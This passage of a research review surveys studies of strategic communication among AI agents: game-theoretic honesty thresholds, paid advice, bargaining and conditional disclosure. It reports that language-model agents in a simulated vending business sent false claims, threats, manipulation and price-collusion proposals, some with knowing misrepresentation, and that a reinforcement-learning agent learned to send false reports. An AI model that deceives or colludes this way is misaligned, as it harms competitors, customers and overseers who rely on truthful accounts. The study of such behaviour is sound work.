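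To test whether the models could play the equilibrium at all, the researchers told them how many intervals it has. The four reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. But the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. When the receiver has already learned the sender's habits, vagueness only adds mistakes, which increase the sender's loss too. The models were therefore open in a setting where openness benefited the sender, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

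### Language models in business

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies a less tidy setting, where agents can discuss many things and lie about any of them. In Vending-Bench Arena, typically four language-model agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. They set prices, buy stock, trade with one another and send private emails. Their instructions are to run the business profitably, and neither encourage nor discourage deception. The study covers 2,583 emails from 20 simulations with 13 models.

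A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. Li and colleagues count an email as misaligned if it contains a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Misaligned emails made up 12.6 percent of the total and occurred in every simulation. Not all of them were dishonest. In one, an agent invited a competitor to agree on prices of $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water. That offer may have been sincere towards the competitor and would have harmed only the customers. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails, or roughly 8 percent of all emails, contained false factual claims.

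An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the same counterparty had recently sent it one, which would raise a 12 percent chance to about 18 percent. The association remained when the researchers compared each agent only with itself, so it doesn't simply reflect some agents being worse than others. The odds were also 1.58 times as high when the agent's inventory was low. An agent short of stock depends more on its competitors and so has more to gain from misleading them, but it may also just be checking its facts less carefully. Misaligned emails became less common as the year went on. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, although few emails had the data needed to test it.

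It is unclear how many of the false claims were lies. Among 218 misaligned emails with a readable summary of the sender's reasoning, 33 showed clear intent, mostly to collude, but none of the 131 false claims in that group did. However, in 69 other emails that had passed as harmless, the sender's reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73 percent of those cases they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day.

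The 12.6 percent figure is fairly stable across classifiers, with models from two other companies giving 11.5 and 10.4 percent. All three figures may be too low, because when one of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, the main classifier caught only 57 percent of those the researcher considered misaligned. With the other two classifiers, the link to low inventory was weaker and could have been due to chance. All the associations are observational, so a misaligned email may not have caused the next one.

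More capable models, measured by their profit when running a business alone, were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, and they did not single out weaker competitors. The comparison included only twelve models, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

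## What makes an informed agent share more of what it knows?

A receiver can rarely change a sender's goals, but it may be able to change how much the sender gains by misleading it, for example by depending less on the sender. Sreenivas and Larson tested how much this helps, and then let the sender charge for its information.

### A receiver that needs the sender less

The sender's only choice is a probability p, which it commits to before each episode. At every step, it recommends the receiver's best action with probability p, and otherwise recommends the action that is best for itself.

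The lowest p that a receiver will accept depends on three quantities. V_RR is the receiver's expected total reward if it always follows the advice that is best for itself. V_RS is its reward if it always follows the advice that is best for the sender, and U₀ is what it earns alone. Listening is worthwhile if

p · V_RR + (1 − p) · V_RS ≥ U₀

Subtracting V_RS from both sides and dividing by V_RR − V_RS gives

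p ≥ (U₀ − V_RS) / (V_RR − V_RS)

The sender's reward falls as p rises, so it chooses the lowest p that satisfies this condition, or 0 if the right-hand side is negative.

In the letter example, the employer earns 1/3 per student from the advice best for itself and −1/3 from the advice best for the professor, which is to hire everyone. Without advice, it hires nobody and earns 0. The lowest acceptable p is (0 + 1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. Both kinds of advice include hiring the strong students, so the professor recommends all of them and half of the weak ones, as before. If the employer could instead earn 1/6 per student by screening applicants itself, p would have to be at least 3/4, and the professor could recommend only a quarter of the weak students.

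When Sreenivas and Larson trained agents on the letter game, the professor kept each scheme for 50 students, and the employer could see the scheme. The professor learned either to recommend all the strong students and 45 percent of the weak ones, or to use nearly the same scheme with the meanings of the two letters swapped. This is close to the theoretical optimum, and the professor learned it without a penalty for dishonesty.

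The main experiment takes place on a 10×10 grid that always contains one apple and one diamond. The receiver values only apples. An angle sets how far the sender's interests conflict with the receiver's. At 0° the sender also values only apples, at 90° it values only diamonds, and at 60° it values an apple at 0.50 and a diamond at 0.87. The receiver sees either about 10 or about 50 percent of the grid. At each step it can follow the sender's advice or move by itself, towards the nearest apple in view or at random if it sees none. Rewards per episode are about 21 lower than the value of the objects collected, so they can be negative.

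| At 60° | Receiver sees about 10% | Receiver sees about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's reward, alone | −20.81 | 11.69 |
| Receiver's reward, with advice | 11.00 | 43.29 |
| Sender's reward | 49.35 | 18.16 |
| Apples collected | 31.32 | 64.64 |
| Diamonds collected | 62.36 | 8.27 |

With the narrow view, the sender mostly chose p = 0, which meant giving no advice for the receiver's sake. The receiver still gained by listening, because the sender wanted some apples too. With the wide view, the sender chose higher values of p, and the receiver collected twice as many apples. Advice raised the receiver's reward by about 32 in both cases. The better-informed receiver needed advice less but got better advice, and these effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

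The formula accounts for the narrow view but not for the wide one. With the wide view, a receiver that followed purely selfish advice earned about 11, nearly what it earned alone, so by the formula an honesty of about 0.02 should have been enough to keep it listening. The formula probably fails here because it assumes a receiver takes all of the advice or none of it. On the grid, the receiver decides at every step, so it can ignore a detour whenever it sees an apple.

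Sreenivas and Larson repeated the test with a receiver that searched the grid more systematically. Alone, it earned about 10 more than the original receiver with either view. With advice at 60°, it earned 11.86 and 37.91 with the two views, which is no clear improvement. In this experiment, a larger view helped the receiver much more than a better search method.

### Paying for information

In a second version, the sender offers a contract that fixes both p and a share c of the receiver's reward, which the sender will keep. If the receiver refuses, it gets no advice for that episode. A high enough share makes full honesty the sender's best choice. The threshold is

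ĉ = (V_SS − V_SR) / (V_RR − V_RS)

where V_SS is the sender's reward when the receiver follows the advice that is best for the sender, and V_SR is its reward when the receiver follows the advice that is best for the receiver. The numerator is what honesty costs the sender, and the denominator is what the receiver gains from it. Honesty pays for the sender once its share of that gain covers the cost.

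In the letter example, the threshold is (1 − 1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1. For each weak student hired, the professor gains 1 and the employer loses 1, so the professor would have to take the employer's entire payoff before it stopped caring whether the employer hired weak students. Payment therefore can't make the professor honest, but it can make senders honest in the grid experiment. The rewards there imply a threshold of roughly 0.7 at 60°, and senders facing a narrow-view receiver typically charged 0.8 or more when the angle was below 90°.

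| Receiver sees about 10% | Receiver's reward | Sender's reward | Apples collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, free advice | 53.72 | 53.72 | 74.79 |
| 0°, paid advice | 6.31 | 78.49 | 64.04 |
| 60°, free advice | 11.00 | 49.35 | 31.32 |
| 60°, paid advice | 3.76 | 50.46 | 46.23 |

At 60°, payment made the advice more honest, and the receiver collected about 50% more apples. But the receiver handed over so much of its reward that it ended up worse off than with the selfish free advice.

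At 0° the two agents wanted the same apples, so the sender gave honest advice for free. Letting the sender charge for advice created a conflict between them, and it took most of the receiver's reward, which fell from 53.72 to 6.31. Their combined reward also fell, from about 107 to 85, probably because the receiver refused some offers and then had to search alone.

Receivers with better alternatives kept more. At 0°, a wide-view receiver kept 20.13, while a narrow-view receiver that searched systematically kept 24.91. Sreenivas and Larson report that the stronger searcher tended to reject exploitative contracts.

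These results depend on strong assumptions. The sender commits to p, sees the whole grid, and can compute the best policy for itself and for the receiver, which requires knowing exactly what the receiver wants. Someone must also enforce the contracts.

### A receiver that can also commit

The sender in these experiments makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that a persuader's advantage comes largely from making the first offer, and that earlier researchers confused this with the advantage of knowing more.

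The letter game shows the difference. If the professor recommends a share η of the weak students, up to one half, and the employer hires everyone the professor recommends, the professor gets (1 + 2η)/3 and the employer gets (1 − 2η)/3. These add up to 2/3, so η only determines how the two split that amount. If the employer ignores the letters, both get 0. A professor who moves first can therefore propose η = 1/2 and get the whole 2/3.

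Now suppose the employer moves first and commits to following the letters only if the professor's scheme gives the employer at least as much as the professor. The two payoffs are equal only when η = 0. The professor therefore chooses complete honesty, which earns it 1/3, over being ignored, which earns it nothing.

However, the employer has to be able to commit to what it announces. If the professor disregards the announcement and commits to η = 0.4, the employer gets 1/15 by following the letters and 0 by refusing to. An employer that cares only about the current student will follow them, and the professor can foresee this. A more patient employer could boycott the letters for a while, but the professor can also threaten to stop sending informative ones.

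Lin, Zhu and colleagues therefore look for agreements that both sides commit to together. One standard candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. In the letter game this product is (1 − 4η²)/9, which is largest at η = 0, so the solution is again full honesty.

The researchers tested this account with five language models, each told to be rational and to care only about its own payoffs. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave answers close to the known solutions on standard tasks, and they dropped the other three models. In a mathematical version of the repeated letter game, o3 averaged 0.66 out of a possible 0.67 when the same side always made the offers. When the two sides took turns, the side that made the final offer got 0.49, compared with 0.33 for an even split.

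Taking turns therefore moved the outcome only about halfway towards an even split. The paper describes ten of twelve runs as ending near 0.33 and two near 0.66, but those runs would average 0.39. That fits the ordinary bargaining game run for comparison, which averaged 0.40, better than it fits the letter game. The models were also working out how a rational player should behave, possibly with help from game theory in their training data, so the results are weak evidence about how agents that learn from reward would bargain.

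### Receivers that keep learning

A receiver doesn't have to announce a threat if it can learn that a sender is unreliable. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) reports an early experiment that shows how much difference this ability to learn can make. Six agents exchanged messages while exploring a grid, and each earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had visited. The researchers trained all six as a team, then replaced one with an agent that maximized only its own reward. The other five could not learn during this stage.

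The new, self-interested agent learned to send false reports about which cells it had covered. It scored 103.7 on average, compared with 45.5 when it couldn't send messages, while the average score of the other five agents fell from 67.1 to 45.6. When the researchers let those five resume learning, their average recovered to 60.8, the self-interested agent's fell to 32.9, and its false messages no longer gave it any advantage.

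The other agents learned not to be misled, but this didn't make the self-interested agent honest, so they still lacked whatever it could have told them about its part of the grid. The researchers trained only one side at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how the self-interested agent would have responded to the others' learning. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, where the sender kept adapting to a receiver that adjusted faster, the messages stayed informative.

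### Disclosure with conditions

An agent can prove some of its private information. Suppose the professor could attach an exam result that nobody can fake. The professor would attach one for every strong student, so the employer would take a missing result as a sign of weakness. Economists call this unraveling, and in the letter game it produces full honesty without any commitment.

Unraveling can fail if proving one fact also exposes another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute territory. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share, and Country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

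Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong Country 2 would win with probability 0.8, so it accepts nothing below 0.7, while a weak one would win with probability 0.4 and accepts 0.3. If Country 1 thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that its opponent is strong, its best offer is 0.3, and a strong Country 2 then fights. That war gives Country 1 an expected payoff of 0.1 and Country 2 an expected payoff of 0.7, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave 0.8 to Country 2.

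Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack. Country 2 therefore keeps them out, and the war happens even though proof was available.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each country hands its decisions to a device that can examine the other country's device before acting. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if Country 1's device is bound not to exploit the weak point and to offer a strong opponent 0.8. A country that submits a different device gets neither the information nor the cooperation.

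They prove that with such devices, any achievable set of payoffs can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it while withholding their information from it. This includes every outcome that meets that condition and in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

A rule such as "I disclose if you disclose" can become circular when both sides use it. The devices in the proof avoid this by checking whether the other device is exactly the expected one, so they would reject an equally cooperative device with a different design. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct less rigid computer programs, though a player might then gain a very small amount by deviating.

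All of this requires agents that can inspect each other's programs and trust that those programs will run. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current systems lacked these abilities, and they present their result as an upper bound on what cooperation could achieve. Neural networks are a particular obstacle because other agents cannot understand their parameters, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). They instead had language models write policies as source code and revise each policy after reading the other agent's code. This worked in simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but agents in such tasks have little reason to hide anything.

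In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), agents propose actions, and the environment enforces the joint plan if everyone agrees to it, so no inspection is needed. The method addresses broken promises but not private information, because all the agents see the same state.

### When true advice does harm

Even a sender that wants only to help can leave the receiver worse off by telling the truth. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a game between a defender and an attacker. The state is A or B with equal probability. The defender guesses the state or declines to, and the attacker chooses L or R at the same time. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

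| Defender | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses incorrectly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, a guess is wrong half the time, so it earns the defender an average of −4 against L and −3 against R. Declining earns 1 against L and 3 against R, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and plays R, which gives the defender 3.

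Suppose the defender can now speak privately with an AI that knows the state and shares the defender's goal. Once the defender knows the truth, guessing correctly earns more than declining, whatever the attacker does. The attacker knows the AI is there and expects it to tell the truth and the defender to act on it, so the attacker switches to L. The defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2, even though the AI was honest and the defender made the best use of what it said.

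The obedience constraint doesn't protect a receiver from a third party that changes its behaviour because it expects the receiver to be informed.

The AI could restore the defender's payoff of 3 if it could commit to withholding the truth by staying silent and the attacker knew about the commitment. A promise wouldn't work, because if the attacker believed the AI and played R, the AI could raise the defender's payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking the promise.

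Unraveling can hurt the defender even more when the attacker also sees what the AI discloses. In another game by Mattsson and colleagues, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can publicly prove the defender's type. Without the AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI, a strong defender is proven strong, which deters the attacker and gives the defender 3. But when the AI stays silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and makes a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5.

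These are constructed examples, so they prove that such harm is possible but not that it is common. Mattsson and colleagues also give a case where the AI does best by revealing only part of what it knows. Of four equally likely states, two are useful only to the defender and two only to the attacker. If the AI publicly reveals the state every time, the defender's average payoff is 1/2, the same as with no information. If it reveals the state only when that helps the defender, and sends a single uninformative message in the other two states, the average rises to 3/4.
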